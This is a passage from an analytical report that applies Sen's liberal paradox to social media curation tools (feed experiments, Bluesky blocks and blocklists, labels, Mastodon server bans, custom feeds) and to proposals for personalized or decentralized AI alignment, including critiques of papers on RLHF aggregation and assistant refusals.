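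The amounts reflect several motives. Bursztyn and colleagues emphasize social exclusion, which is a material externality, like Tom's lost conversation about the debate. But a student might also pay to get friends off TikTok because it seems bad for them, which is a nosy preference. The experiment also concerns whether people use a platform at all, and students who would like everyone to leave TikTok might be happy to let everyone choose their own filters on it.

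### Experiments that change people's feeds

Most well-known experiments on feeds measured only the people whose feeds they changed, but some still provide evidence about effects on others.

One of them rules out effects on others by design. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) tested a political news service with sliders that let people adjust how liberal or conservative its articles were on each of 11 topics. In late 2021, 102 Americans used the service. Half had the sliders, and the rest could only vote articles up or down. Liu and colleagues rated the articles' extremeness from 0 for the political centre to 2 for the far left or right, and divided participants into thirds by how extreme their initial recommendations were.

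| Initial recommendations | Change in extremeness with sliders |
|---|---|
| Least extreme third | +0.15 |
| Middle third | −0.43 |
| Most extreme third | −0.40 |

The sliders therefore moved recommendations towards the centre in the two thirds that started further out, and away from it in the remaining third. The increase of 0.15 could be due to chance. The difference between it and the decrease of 0.12 among similar people without sliders is significant only under a fairly lenient statistical test, and each group had only about 17 people. The recommendations also became less politically varied, to about the same degree with and without sliders.

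Each participant had a separately trained recommender and drew on the same fixed stock of articles, so one person's slider settings couldn't change what anyone else saw. The study therefore isolates what people do with more control. Its results are some evidence against the fear that everyone would choose a more partisan feed, but they can't show what would happen to other people's feeds on a service with shared data.

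The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, run by academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a sample of consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first instead of the usual algorithmic feed. Participants spent much less time on the platforms and were less active. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes didn't change detectably, although the study could detect effects as small as about 0.03 standard deviations.

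Guess and colleagues measured how a chronological feed affected participants while nearly everyone else kept the algorithm. The people whose posts they saw were still writing for an audience that the algorithm selected. If everyone had switched, different posts might have succeeded and people might have written different ones. Participants also became less active, which suggests an effect on their friends. They probably liked and commented less, and Eckles and colleagues had shown that people who get less feedback are less inclined to keep posting. Neither experiment measured this whole sequence, so the size of the effect on friends is unknown.

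X users could choose between the platform's algorithm and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to one or the other and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched from it to the algorithm became more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. For instance, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching in the other direction had no such effect.

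Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people who switch it off keep following the accounts they found through it, so those accounts' posts still appear in their chronological feeds. This may explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effect when they removed the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

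This experiment is closer to user sovereignty than most because it assigned people to settings that every user could choose. But it measured only the participants' own opinions, follows and feeds. Its effects could also have reached participants' followers through reposts, and people who don't use X if it influenced how participants voted. With so few participants among X's millions of users, either effect would have been too small to notice.

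Another of the election experiments removed reshared posts from participants' Facebook feeds, which is roughly what a participant would experience if all their friends stopped resharing. *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, the Niskanen Center's interview with Andrew Guess about the project, reports that reducing reshared content did not change political attitudes. According to the study's title, reshares also amplify political news. So when friends stop resharing, people see a different mix of posts, but their opinions may stay much the same, at least for a few months. The experiment couldn't measure what happens when a whole network reshares less, because participants' friends still saw the reshared posts and could talk about them.

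The experiment with the clearest implications for other people concerns political hostility. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered participants' feeds on X in real time. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. The extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. The 1,256 participants took part for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, and their feeds were unaltered for the first three days.

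The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity* (2024) reports how warmly participants felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Moving hostile posts down the feed raised this score by 2.11 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and adding hostile posts lowered it by 2.48 points (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American partisan feeling.

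The people whose feeds changed came to feel differently about other people, so these effects are relevant to Tom's fear that what Ruth reads will affect how she treats Ines. If Ruth's feed can make her like a group less within a week, his fear has some basis. But a two-point shift on a feeling thermometer is far less serious than an assault, and the experiment didn't measure how participants treated anyone from the other party.

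Piccardi and colleagues also measured reposts, which determine how much of a change in one feed reaches others. Participants with extra hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group. Those with fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in their control group. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Piccardi and colleagues think any real effect would be small. But in the earlier model of reposting, where each person has 90 followers, a post would reach about 170 people on average at a repost rate of 0.52% and about 2,400 at 1.07%. If everyone's feed changed in this way, a difference that an experiment of this size can't reliably detect could still matter a great deal to people who see posts through reposts.

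Feed choices also affect authors. Participants looked at an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile by the study's definition, and the extension cut their exposure to such posts by 91%. Each person who chose this ranking would therefore take roughly 15 views a day from people who write hostile posts. The effect on any one author is negligible with a few hundred participants, but a million users would take away about 15 million views a day, enough for some authors to change what they write.

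## Blocks, blocklists, custom feeds and server bans in use

One user who ranks hostile posts lower takes a handful of views a day from their authors, too few to notice. Some social networks give all their users much stronger tools, and Bluesky makes most of the results public. The network has grown to more than 45 million users, according to Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, and anybody with the technical skill can look up who blocks whom. The tools differ in how far they reach beyond the person who uses them:

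| Tool | Who decides | Who else it affects | What those people can find out or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mute | one user | nobody directly | nothing, since mutes are private |
| Block | one user | the blocked account, and sometimes people reading the conversation | see the block, but not lift it |
| Hiding a reply | the author of the thread | the person who replied and everyone reading the thread | open a screen with the hidden replies |
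| Shared blocklist | the list's maker, for all subscribers | every account on the list | look up the list and ask its maker for removal |
| Label | a labelling service, for subscribers who act on its labels | every account it labels | look up the label and complain to the service |
| Server ban | a server's administrators | members of both servers | read the server's record of bans, if it publishes one, or move to another server |
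| Custom feed | the feed's maker | authors whose posts the feed leaves out | look at the feed and guess its rule, if the maker hasn't explained it |

### Mutes

When Ann mutes Ben on Bluesky, his posts disappear from her feeds and notifications. Other people still see them, and Ben doesn't find out, according to a description of the system on HackerNoon. Bluesky (2023) explains that an app can carry out a mute by itself, because a mute changes only what the person muting sees.

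A mute is therefore about as personal as a curation choice can be. It affects others only indirectly, for example when Ann no longer likes or reposts what Ben writes. But it also protects Ann the least. If Ben writes insults under everything she posts, her friends still read the insults, and she no longer knows what they say.

### Blocks

If either Ann or Ben blocks the other on Bluesky, neither can read the other's posts while logged in, and neither can like, follow, mention or reply to the other. They can talk only if both are willing. When Ann and Ben disagreed about whether muting was her business or his, both had a claim to the decision. In such disputes, Bluesky gives the decision to whoever wants to be left alone.

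A block can also hide posts from other people. Bluesky says that Ben's old replies disappear from Ann's view but stay in his own records, and come back if she lifts the block. If he used unofficial software to reply to her despite the block, software that follows the network's rules would hide his reply from everyone. Ruth, who has no quarrel with either of them, may also see a notice in her feed in place of one of their posts. Parakeet's *Todo*, a task list for an independent program that imitates Bluesky's servers, calls this a "nuclear block". The program already hid posts when the reader and the author had blocked each other, but had yet to do so when the block was between the author and someone they were replying to.

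So if Ben makes a false claim about vaccines, Ann corrects him and he blocks her, Ruth may no longer see the claim and the correction together. But hiding the exchange from bystanders is valuable when Ben is harassing Ann and she blocks him. People who post insults under someone's posts often want an audience, and this kind of block takes some of it away, which a mute does not.

Ben can discover the block by visiting Ann's profile. Anyone else can discover it too, because independent servers need the block data to enforce it. Bluesky considered publishing a coded index that would let servers check a given pair of accounts without listing every block, but found that anyone could still test the index for particular people with some computing. Bono, Liu and colleagues warn in *Self-Moderation in the Decentralized Era* that public blocks may carry a stigma or lead to public shaming. The person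 who blocks may also be at risk if a harasser takes the public record as a provocation.

In November 2024, by contrast, X stopped letting people use blocks to hide their public posts. Morris (2024) reports in *Blocked users on Elon Musk’s X can once again see your posts* that blocked people can now read these posts but can't engage with them, follow the author or message the author. In ABC News' *You may have blocked someone on X*, the company argues that people could use blocks to spread harmful or private information about somebody while hiding it from them. This is a real problem for someone like Ines, who can't answer a rumour about her bakery if the person spreading it has blocked her. But the computer scientist Thomas Ristenpart, who co-founded a clinic for victims of technological abuse, told ABC News that survivors of violence by a partner need to control who sees their posts, because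 abusers use posts to stalk them.

Blocking never completely stopped a stalker or the subject of a rumour from reading public posts. Bluesky concedes that a blocked person can read them by logging out, but says the added friction is what matters. X removed that friction for both. It could instead have let blocked users see only posts that mention them, which would have addressed much of its own argument for the change with less risk to people in hiding.

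### Control over replies

The author of a Bluesky post can also decide who may reply to it. According to Bluesky's *Thread gates*, the author can allow replies only from people the post mentions, accounts the author follows, the author's followers or members of a list, and can combine up to five such rules.

Two further tools apply to replies and quotations that have already been posted. Frazee (2024), in *New Anti-Toxicity Features on Bluesky*, explains that whoever starts a thread can move replies behind a "Hidden replies" screen for everyone. Users can also detach their post from someone else's quotation of it. Suppose Tom wrongly announces that the town's water is unsafe, and Ines replies with the laboratory's results. Tom can hide her reply so that every reader has to click to see it. If she quotes his post to correct it, he can detach the post, and her followers will see her correction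 without his post.

These settings aren't curation choices in this report's sense, because Tom uses them to shape what other people see. In terms of voting by committees, Ines's reply appears in Ruth's ordinary view of the thread only if Tom leaves it there. The case for giving him this power is that a post can attract hundreds of abusive replies in an hour, and without such tools its author has to host them all. Frazee acknowledges that people often quote posts to correct misinformation, and says Bluesky hopes that labels and user-written notes will make up for the lost corrections. Hidden replies and detached quotations are also public data, so an outside developer could build a tool that shows which authors hide corrections, although few readers would think to check.

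Bluesky now makes some of these decisions itself. In October 2025, it began an experiment that hides replies behind an extra click if it identifies them as toxic, spammy, off-topic or in bad faith, unless the reader follows their author. Daily reports of anti-social behaviour then fell by about 79%. This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Even if the new display caused the whole fall, people may have reported fewer bad replies because they saw fewer, though just as many were written.

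### Shared blocklists

Blocking accounts one at a time doesn't work against a crowd. Outside developers built tools for Twitter that could block a troll and all the troll's followers together, which made it harder for them to flood someone with abuse, according to an opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Twitter communities also maintained shared blocklists, which filtered out accounts that the platform tolerated. According to the Inquirer piece, changes under Elon Musk made mass blocking unworkable.

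Bluesky built shared lists into the service in September 2023. Anyone can make one, and whoever subscribes blocks every account on it, including accounts that the list's maker adds later. Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2026), in *Open or Blocked Skies?*, counted the results in a snapshot of 34 million accounts from April 2025:

| | Blocks by individuals | Blocks through lists with subscribers |
|---|---|---|
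| Share of users who block this way | 12.6% | 2.52% |
| Share of users blocked this way | 27.6% | 8.78% |
| Number of blocks | 119 million | 16.1 billion |

About 860,000 people who use blocklists produced 135 times as many blocks through them as everyone who blocked by hand. Each list user blocks nearly 19,000 accounts this way on average. Nine in ten people who block by hand block 35 accounts or fewer.

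Few subscribers can have looked at the accounts they block. About 15,000 people, or 0.043% of all users, made the active lists. The 100 most popular lists, which account for about two thirds of subscribers, were made by 79 people. The most popular list has 379,036 subscribers. If its maker added Ines by mistake, that one person would block her for all of them at once. She couldn't reply to or follow them, and they wouldn't see her posts.

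The subscribers agreed to this and can leave whenever they like, but Ines never agreed and can't take herself off the list. Bluesky doesn't notify people when somebody lists them, although the lists are public and outside tools make them searchable. If she blocks someone who made an ordinary list of recommended accounts, the service removes her from it. As Frazee explains, this doesn't work for moderation lists, because it would defeat their purpose. A harasser could leave any list by blocking its maker. The rule makes sense, but someone listed by mistake can only ask the maker to remove them.

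Blocklists include some accounts by mistake. Sokoto and colleagues cite users who report that they were listed despite harmless or minimal activity. They also found that 31.7% of listed accounts have never posted, including some on lists against spam. That is weaker evidence of mistakes, because an account that never posts can still be a nuisance by following thousands of strangers. People also block accounts they have no experience of. A post on a personal blog, Applied Humanism's *What 143,000 Blocks Actually Mean* (2026), describes what happened after Bluesky executives announced a new product called Attie in March 2026. Within days, Attie's account was the second most blocked on the network, although most of the people who blocked it had never seen a post from it. Some may have been using the block as a protest.

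Still, an account on one list is rarely on many others. Sokoto and colleagues compared all pairs of active lists and found that 99.63% had almost no members in common. Lists against trolls, bots and other bad behaviour are the most common kind, at 23.4% of lists, while political lists make up only 7.7%. But political lists attract the most subscribers. Six of the 15 most popular lists are political, with titles such as "MAGA" and "Far right accounts", and together they have 721,792 subscriptions. Protection from harassment is the best argument for shared lists, but much of their use is closer to choosing congenial company, which worried Sunstein.

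### What the records show about people on the lists

Sokoto and colleagues say that blocking affects the visibility of more than 90% of Bluesky's content. The figure is the share of posts (90.2%) written by people whom at least one other user has blocked. If a cyclist has 100,000 followers and one former friend blocks her, all her posts count as affected. Half of the people blocked by hand were blocked by only one person. Blocks by individuals affect only 0.7% of existing follows, so they mostly separate people who weren't following each other.

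People on blocklists appear to behave worse than others. Software that detects abusive language scored each person's most toxic post on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.66 for people on blocklists, 0.47 for people blocked only by individuals and 0.29 for people nobody had blocked. People on lists also had many more chances to write a toxic post, because they had written an average of 348 posts, compared with 5 for unblocked people. To check for this kind of bias, Sokoto and colleagues matched people of similar visibility, and they report that the differences remained.

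Sokoto and colleagues also tried to estimate how blocking affects the people blocked. In the four weeks after people had been blocked a given number of times, they tended to post more and gain more likes and followers. The researchers suggest that blocked people may push back, or that supporters may rally around them. They conclude that users can shape their surroundings without silencing others.

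The records can't establish that blocks caused the increase. Suppose Ruth writes an angry post about an election and it spreads widely. The post brings her blocks, followers and likes, and she writes more because people are responding. Sokoto and colleagues adjusted for how active and popular each person had been beforehand, but that can't account for a post that suddenly spreads. An average across heavily blocked accounts is also weak evidence about someone like Ines, who has 60 followers and was put on a list by mistake. And no record of posts includes what people decided not to write because they feared being put on a list.

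Bono and colleagues' study has a similar limit. Their models could distinguish heavily blocked users from others with good accuracy, using 86 measures of a person's activity. Bono and colleagues emphasize that they fitted the models to blocks that had already happened. If a measure such as a person's number of replies is correlated with being blocked, the replies may have provoked the blocks, or the same quarrel may have caused both.

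### Labels

A labelling service attaches descriptions such as "spam" or "hate speech" to posts and accounts, and its subscribers choose how to handle the labelled content. Bluesky's *Moderation and Custom Feeds* gives the example of a label from the American Civil Liberties Union that people could use to flag, filter or mute posts. Sokoto and colleagues found 307 active services. The independent ones had issued 34.5 million labels and Bluesky's official ones 12.3 million.

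Labels are less restrictive than blocklists. A subscriber can choose to see a warning instead of hiding the post, so the service's judgement needn't be final. When a label hides a post, it works like a mute, since it doesn't by itself stop the author from replying to the subscriber. Rudy Fraser, who founded the Bluesky community Blacksky, stresses that labelling services can't remove content from anywhere.

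But according to Bluesky's *Labels and moderation*, a label on an account puts a warning on all of that account's posts. If a service labels Tom's account as a source of misinformation because of what he wrote about the water, its subscribers will see the warning on his holiday photographs too. A service that publicly labels his account "hate speech" is also accusing him of something, whereas a subscriber who blocks him may simply dislike him.

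### Server bans on Mastodon

Mastodon is a social network made up of many independently run servers that exchange posts. Each member joins through one server, whose administrators set its rules. Administrators can also cut off another server, which users call defederation. Members of the two servers can then no longer exchange posts, and the software deletes the follows between them.

Ruth may therefore lose a friend on another server although neither of them chose it. She chose only which server to join, though in principle she can move to another and take her contacts with her. But administrators have a good reason to block whole servers. Only the administrators of a harasser's own server can punish the harasser. If they won't, the victim's administrators can try to persuade them, ignore the problem, or block or filter their server. Many administrators are also volunteers who can't deal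 with each abusive account separately.

Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, studied 214 of these bans on Mastodon and Pleroma, a compatible system, in 2021 and 2022. They followed 258 people on banned servers and 150 on the servers that banned them, all of whom had replied to someone on the other server in the three months before the ban. They matched each person with a similar user unaffected by any ban, and compared how many posts they all wrote in the 13 weeks before and after.

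| Median posts per week | Week before the ban | Week after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| People on the banned servers | 18.5 | 13 |
| Their matches | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| People on the banning servers | 17 | 13 |
| Their matches | 15 | 13 |

Activity on the banned servers fell immediately by about 21%, with a plausible range of 11% to 31%, according to a statistical model that also accounts for trends over time. Colglazier and colleagues found no clear effect on the banning servers. They concluded that bans affect the two sides unequally, so a community can protect itself without losing activity.

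The first finding is fairly convincing, but the claim of asymmetry is less so. Posting on the banning servers fell by an estimated 8% or so, with a plausible range from a 22% fall to a 7% rise. People there could have cut their posting as much as people on the banned servers did, and a study of 150 people might have missed it. The difference between the two estimates is also small enough to be due to chance.

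The bans made no detectable difference to how toxic people's posts were on either side. This isn't surprising, because the software doesn't tell members of a banned server that a ban has happened or why. The result hardly matters if the aim is to shield members of the banning server, but it is evidence against the idea that bans teach people to behave better. Colglazier and colleagues counted everyone who had replied to people on the other server, whether or not they had done anything wrong, so the fall in posting probably includes people who lost an audience because of somebody else's behaviour.

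Matching also can't make these bans equivalent to a randomized experiment, because administrators choose which servers to ban and when. They often do so after a conflict, which may itself have driven people away from the banned server. Some people may have continued under new accounts elsewhere, which would look like a fall in posting. The study covers only public posts, the three months after each ban, and servers that publish their bans.

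### Who makes the custom feeds

A custom feed on Bluesky is a ranking or selection of posts that one user makes and others can add to their app alongside the company's own feeds. Zhou and colleagues analysed 88,302 custom feeds and consider them the first large-scale case of middleware for recommendations.

The feeds depend on a much smaller number of tools, however. Bluesky's own app doesn't include a way to make a custom feed, and most people use an outside service that requires no programming. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which such services hosted 85% of all custom feeds in 2024. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) reports that the largest service hosted 35,415 feeds and the next largest 2,302. Zhou and colleagues also interviewed the developers of two of the most widely used tools, one of whom had built and maintained a tool alone.

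This concentration is of infrastructure rather than judgement, since people with quite different tastes can use the same feed-building service. A service could still shape many feeds by what it makes easy to build, and most custom feeds simply collect posts that contain certain keywords. It could also take thousands of feeds offline by closing.

How concentrated judgement is depends on which feeds people use. *Bluesky* (2024), a study of the complete network in its early period, found that a small number of feeds and very active users accounted for most of the engagement. By 2026, Graze, a popular feed-building service, hosted thousands of feeds, many with tens of thousands of users, according to *Paper Skygest* (2026), a paper about a feed that shows researchers new publications shared by people they follow. The maker of a popular feed doesn't necessarily have much power, since readers can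 switch to another feed in seconds, and authors whom the feed leaves out can still reach their followers. The 79 people behind the most popular blocklists have more power over individuals, because a listed person loses contact with every subscriber.

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 feed makers, whose feeds had from fewer than 100 likes to more than 10,000, along with the two developers. They found that feed makers are unpaid hobbyists who cover costs such as server hosting themselves. Some want only to provide a useful stream of posts, while others run their feed as a community, with rules and volunteer moderators. Feed makers get little feedback, and Bluesky doesn't share with them its detailed data on how people interact with posts. Only a few have the skill to build a feed that adapts to each reader, as Bluesky's can. These conditions favour Bluesky's own feeds and make other feeds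 likely to decline when their makers lose interest.

None of these studies measured what share of all the posts people see comes through custom feeds, so they can't show how many users' choices pass through a few curators. Blocklist subscribers are 2.52% of all accounts, but many accounts are dormant. Even if every subscriber were among the roughly 4.7 million people who had posted at least ten times, only 18% of that group would rely on a list. So most active users seem to leave these decisions to their own blocks and to the company.

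## What the theorem implies for giving each person their own aligned AI

Making a custom feed takes some technical skill or an outside service, and most people never try. An AI assistant could turn a plain request, such as "less shouting and more about the school board", into a filter. It could also answer questions, write letters and apply for jobs. People disagree about how such assistants should behave, much as they disagree about feeds, and some writers propose the same solution for both. Under this approach, called decentralized alignment when applied to AI, developers make each system act as its own user wants instead of aligning one system with everybody at once. Some of the arguments for it rely on Sen's theorem.

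### Mishra's case against one model for everyone

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies the theorems of Arrow and Sen to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of making language models behave as people want. Raters compare a model's outputs and say which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train software that scores outputs, and then train the model to produce outputs with high scores. Since raters disagree, pooling their comparisons aggregates conflicting preferences.

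Different ways of pooling raters' rankings can favour different outputs. In Mishra's example, 30% of raters rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. If the rule picks the output with the most first choices, output 2 wins with 45%. If the rule eliminates the output with the fewest first choices and transfers its supporters' votes to their second choice, output 1 wins with 55%. (Mishra's text matches these winners to the wrong rules.) Mishra therefore wants developers to publish the voting rule they use.

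Mishra draws a stronger conclusion from Sen's theorem. Each rater has a "protected domain" of choices that concern only them, such as which stereotypes about gender or race they expect the system to avoid. Mishra argues that no democratically trained model can respect the private preferences of more than one rater regardless of what the others want, and that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some way. Mishra recommends instead a family of models, each aligned with a particular group or built for a particular task.

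Sen proved that any rule fails for *some* preferences, so even if his theorem applied here, it would not show that every user must be disappointed. If all the users of a model want it to avoid the same stereotypes, one model can satisfy them all on that point.

### An example without a contradiction

Mishra illustrates the theorem by adapting Sen's story of Prude and Lewd. Two raters, A and B, consider three outputs about a political party called X:

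- Output 1: X is fascist.
- Output 2: X is not fascist.
- Output 3: X has a complicated agenda that fits neither description.

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Output 3 | Output 1 | Output 2 |
| B | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 1 |

A strongly opposes the party but would rather stay neutral than reveal this. B is happy to defend it openly.

Mishra gives B the final say between outputs 1 and 3, and also between outputs 2 and 3. Society then ranks the outputs 2, 3, 1, from best to worst. This ranking satisfies the Pareto principle, although Mishra says it violates it. A and B agree only that output 3 is better than output 1, and the social ranking respects that. The social ranking is also B's own, so it can't violate a preference that A and B share. Mishra may have meant to give A the choice between outputs 1 and 3, but the social ranking would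 be the same, because A also prefers output 3.

We can repair the example by making A decisive between outputs 1 and 2, and B decisive between outputs 2 and 3:

1. A prefers output 1 to output 2, so society ranks 1 above 2.
2. B prefers output 2 to output 3, so society ranks 2 above 3.
3. Both prefer output 3 to output 1, so society ranks 3 above 1.

This is a cycle. A and B now have the same preferences and rights as Ruth and Tom in the proof for two pairs that share a state. So Mishra had chosen suitable rankings but had given one person a right over the wrong pair.

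### A shared output is nobody's personal matter

The repaired example is valid because Sen's proof doesn't require the pairs to concern anything personal. But it is hard to see why A should have the right that the example requires. If one model serves everybody, A would be deciding whether *everyone* hears that X is fascist or that X is not. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019), an economics paper on comparing preferences, makes a similar point about state surveillance. Sen's condition makes sense for the colour of your wallpaper, but if it were applied to surveillance, it would give at least two people dictatorial power over some aspect of what the state does.

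*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that RLHF would pool these two raters' comparisons in a way equivalent to a Borda count. (According to Stanford University's chapter on aggregation, a similar equivalence for a related training method depends on which pairs raters compare, and often fails in practice.) A Borda count with 2, 1 and 0 points for first to last place gives 3 points to output 3, 2 to output 2 and 1 to output 1, so the model would say that X is complicated. This reverses both of the judgements that were supposed to be A's or B's alone. Yet neither has lost any freedom, since both can still say whatever they like about the party.

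For a matter to be personal to A, there must be two social states that differ only in what A gets. When everybody gets the same output, there are no such states, so Sen's condition, as he meant it, does not apply to anything. Arrow's theorem still applies to how the developers pool the ratings.

Giving A and B separate assistants creates the personal matters that were missing. Let a be 1 if A's assistant presents the case for the party and 0 if it doesn't, and define b the same way for B's assistant. Suppose A feels about this case as Ann felt about the sermon, and would rather sit through it than let B hear it, while B feels as Ben did, and would rather miss it than have A miss it.

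| Arrangement | Possible states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | (0,0) and (1,1) | Either state is Pareto efficient, but one person gets the opposite of what they want from the model |
| One model each | all four | Each gets what they want from their own model, leading to (0,1), but both prefer (1,0) |

Mishra's remedy therefore leads to Sen's problem instead of avoiding it, because one model per user gives people rights over their own part of the social state. It satisfies the private preferences that Mishra wanted to protect but ignores a preference that both people share. That may be the right choice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Someone who cared more about unanimous preferences could use the same theorem to argue for the shared model.

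Building a model for a like-minded group only moves the problem to the level of groups. Members share the model's outputs, so none of them has a personal sphere within it, and the group can still have a dispute like Ann and Ben's with another group. Mishra also suggests narrowing a model's subject instead of its audience, such as by building a classroom assistant that avoids racist speech, "suitably defined". But students can disagree about the definition, and if the assistant speaks to the whole class, the same definition will apply to all of them.

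### Separate models for moral disagreements

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, also cite Sen's paradox, but their main argument is simpler. They assume that each cultural group considers every possible action in a situation either acceptable or unacceptable, and they define a universally aligned model as one that does only what all groups accept. They claim that such a model is impossible as soon as two groups disagree about one action, provided that the model can't refuse to act.

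This doesn't follow from the assumptions Habib and colleagues state. Suppose a model has to suggest a dinner recipe. One family finds beef unacceptable and another finds pork unacceptable, so they disagree about both, but the model can suggest lentil soup, which both accept. The argument requires a situation in which no action is acceptable to everyone. Habib and colleagues assume this in a later version, in which each group accepts only its own preferred action. With four groups, a model that chose each group's action equally often would then do something unacceptable to any given group 75% of the time.

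They also consider groups that are less strict. Each group gives its favourite action a value of 1 and every other action a lower value ε, and it is satisfied if the model's actions have an average value of at least τ. A model that divides its actions evenly among N groups fails all of them if

N > (1 − ε) / (τ − ε).

If ε is 0.2 and τ is 0.5, the right-hand side is about 2.7, so three groups are enough.

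Habib and colleagues propose, among other things, a separate expert model for each group and a procedure for resolving conflicts between groups. Separate models would solve the problem if each group judged only what its own members were told. This is plausible for recipes, but moral judgements often extend to what people in other groups are told. People who think it wrong for an assistant to help someone deceive a spouse will probably object whoever the user is. Nosy preferences may therefore be more common in moral disputes than in disputes about taste, which would leave many conflicts for the procedure to resolve.

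### What a refusal is for

The Stanford chapter, in the textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), calls nosy preferences ubiquitous in AI. Its examples include people who don't want others to see bomb-making instructions and people who want AI systems to treat others fairly, keep others' personal data private or avoid deceiving users. It connects these preferences to Sen's theorem through the case of one user who wants free expression and another who wants a safe environment. But those two users disagree, so the Pareto principle doesn't apply to their dispute. An exercise at the end of the chapter is closer to the theorem. Students have to find preferences for which letting all users decide their own feeds conflicts with Pareto efficiency, and then a restriction on preferences that removes the conflict. One such restriction is that everyone cares more about their own feed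 than about all other feeds together.

The chapter is more useful on refusals. An assistant's refusal to explain how to make a drug is paternalistic if it is meant to protect the user and nosy if it is meant to protect others, and in practice it is often meant to do both. I would divide the "nosy" category further, since it covers both disapproval of drugs and fear that someone will be poisoned.

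An assistant aligned with its user has little reason to refuse just because strangers disapprove. If the aim of refusing is to protect the user, the chapter's principles for paternalism apply, including that users should know when a system is overriding them and be able to insist on their original choice. If the aim is to protect someone else, letting the user insist would defeat the purpose. An assistant can't use Sen's theorem to distinguish these cases, because people with any of these motives might rank the outcomes the same way.

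### Alignment with the user or with everyone affected

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two aims that writers about AI often treat as one. *Direct alignment* means that a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever the effect on other people. *Social alignment* means that its goals are consistent with society's broader goals and take into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

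The paper gives an example of how direct alignment and social alignment can each fail. Ted develops software to screen job applicants and leaves out their race so that the results will be fair. The software picks up race indirectly from names, addresses and schools, and makes biased decisions anyway. Ted didn't get what he wanted, so this is a failure of direct alignment. Mark develops a recommender that maximizes engagement on a social network. He learns that it greatly increases political polarization but doesn't change it. Direct alignment has succeeded because the system does what Mark wants, but social alignment has failed because of the polarization.

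Decentralized alignment is direct alignment in which the user is the operator. It would help where Mark's goals conflict with those of his network's users, because users who dislike divisive posts could see fewer of them. But it wouldn't by itself help anyone harmed by what other users choose.

The sermon illustrates a difficulty specific to social alignment. Suppose a system maximizes the sum of everyone's points, and we can compare Ann's points with Ben's. The state (1,0) has 6 points, (0,0) and (1,1) have 5 each, and (0,1) has 4. The system would therefore play the sermon to Ann, who despises it, and keep it from Ben, who would enjoy it. Korinek and Balwit's approach could avoid this, because it would include the people affected only to the extent that society considers desirable. But then society has to decide whether Ann's distaste for Ben's listening should count.

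Korinek and Balwit don't think anyone can construct a complete social ranking in practice. They propose that AI systems instead follow a partial one, which covers only some of the possible comparisons. According to Reddy's *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, they hold that society broadly agrees on avoiding loss of life and harmful discrimination, and that where it disagrees, AI systems should default to respecting fundamental rights.

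In a short student essay, Reddy objects that Sen's theorem is a problem for this fallback. The objection is logically correct. Ann and Ben agree only that (1,0) is better than (0,1). If a system follows that agreement and uses their rights to settle the other comparisons, it gets the same cycles as before. But agreements like theirs are very different from a consensus against killing people, and the theorem gives no reason to weigh the two kinds of agreement equally.

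Reddy concludes that we should concentrate on AI systems tailored to individual users' interests, while mitigating their externalities. This has the same weakness as Mishra's remedy. If Sen's theorem counts against falling back on individual rights, it counts equally against giving each person control of a tailored system. Reddy's proposal is attractive because of the condition about externalities. But to apply that condition, somebody has to decide which effects on other people count and how much of them is too much, which is again a problem of social alignment.

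### Bounds and roles

In *Personalisation within bounds* (March 2023), Kirk and colleagues called for a policy framework that would permit personalization within limits, before public products like ChatGPT offered personal models. They warned that a model tailored to one person may reinforce that person's biases, reduce their identity to a stereotype and narrow the information they see. They also listed risks to society, including unequal access. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025), which draws on their work, says that people who are good with technology may benefit most.

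Unequal access matters more when people are competing. Ben is no worse off if Ann gets better book recommendations than he does, but he may miss out on a flat he wanted if her assistant applies for it within seconds of its being advertised.

There is a strong case for setting bounds on personal assistants, but Sen's theorem gives little help in deciding where they should be. Under Saari and Petron's limit on rights, which depends on where options fall in people's rankings, Ann's dislike of a preacher could be enough to restrict Ben's assistant. Bounds based on actual damage to people's interests would avoid this.

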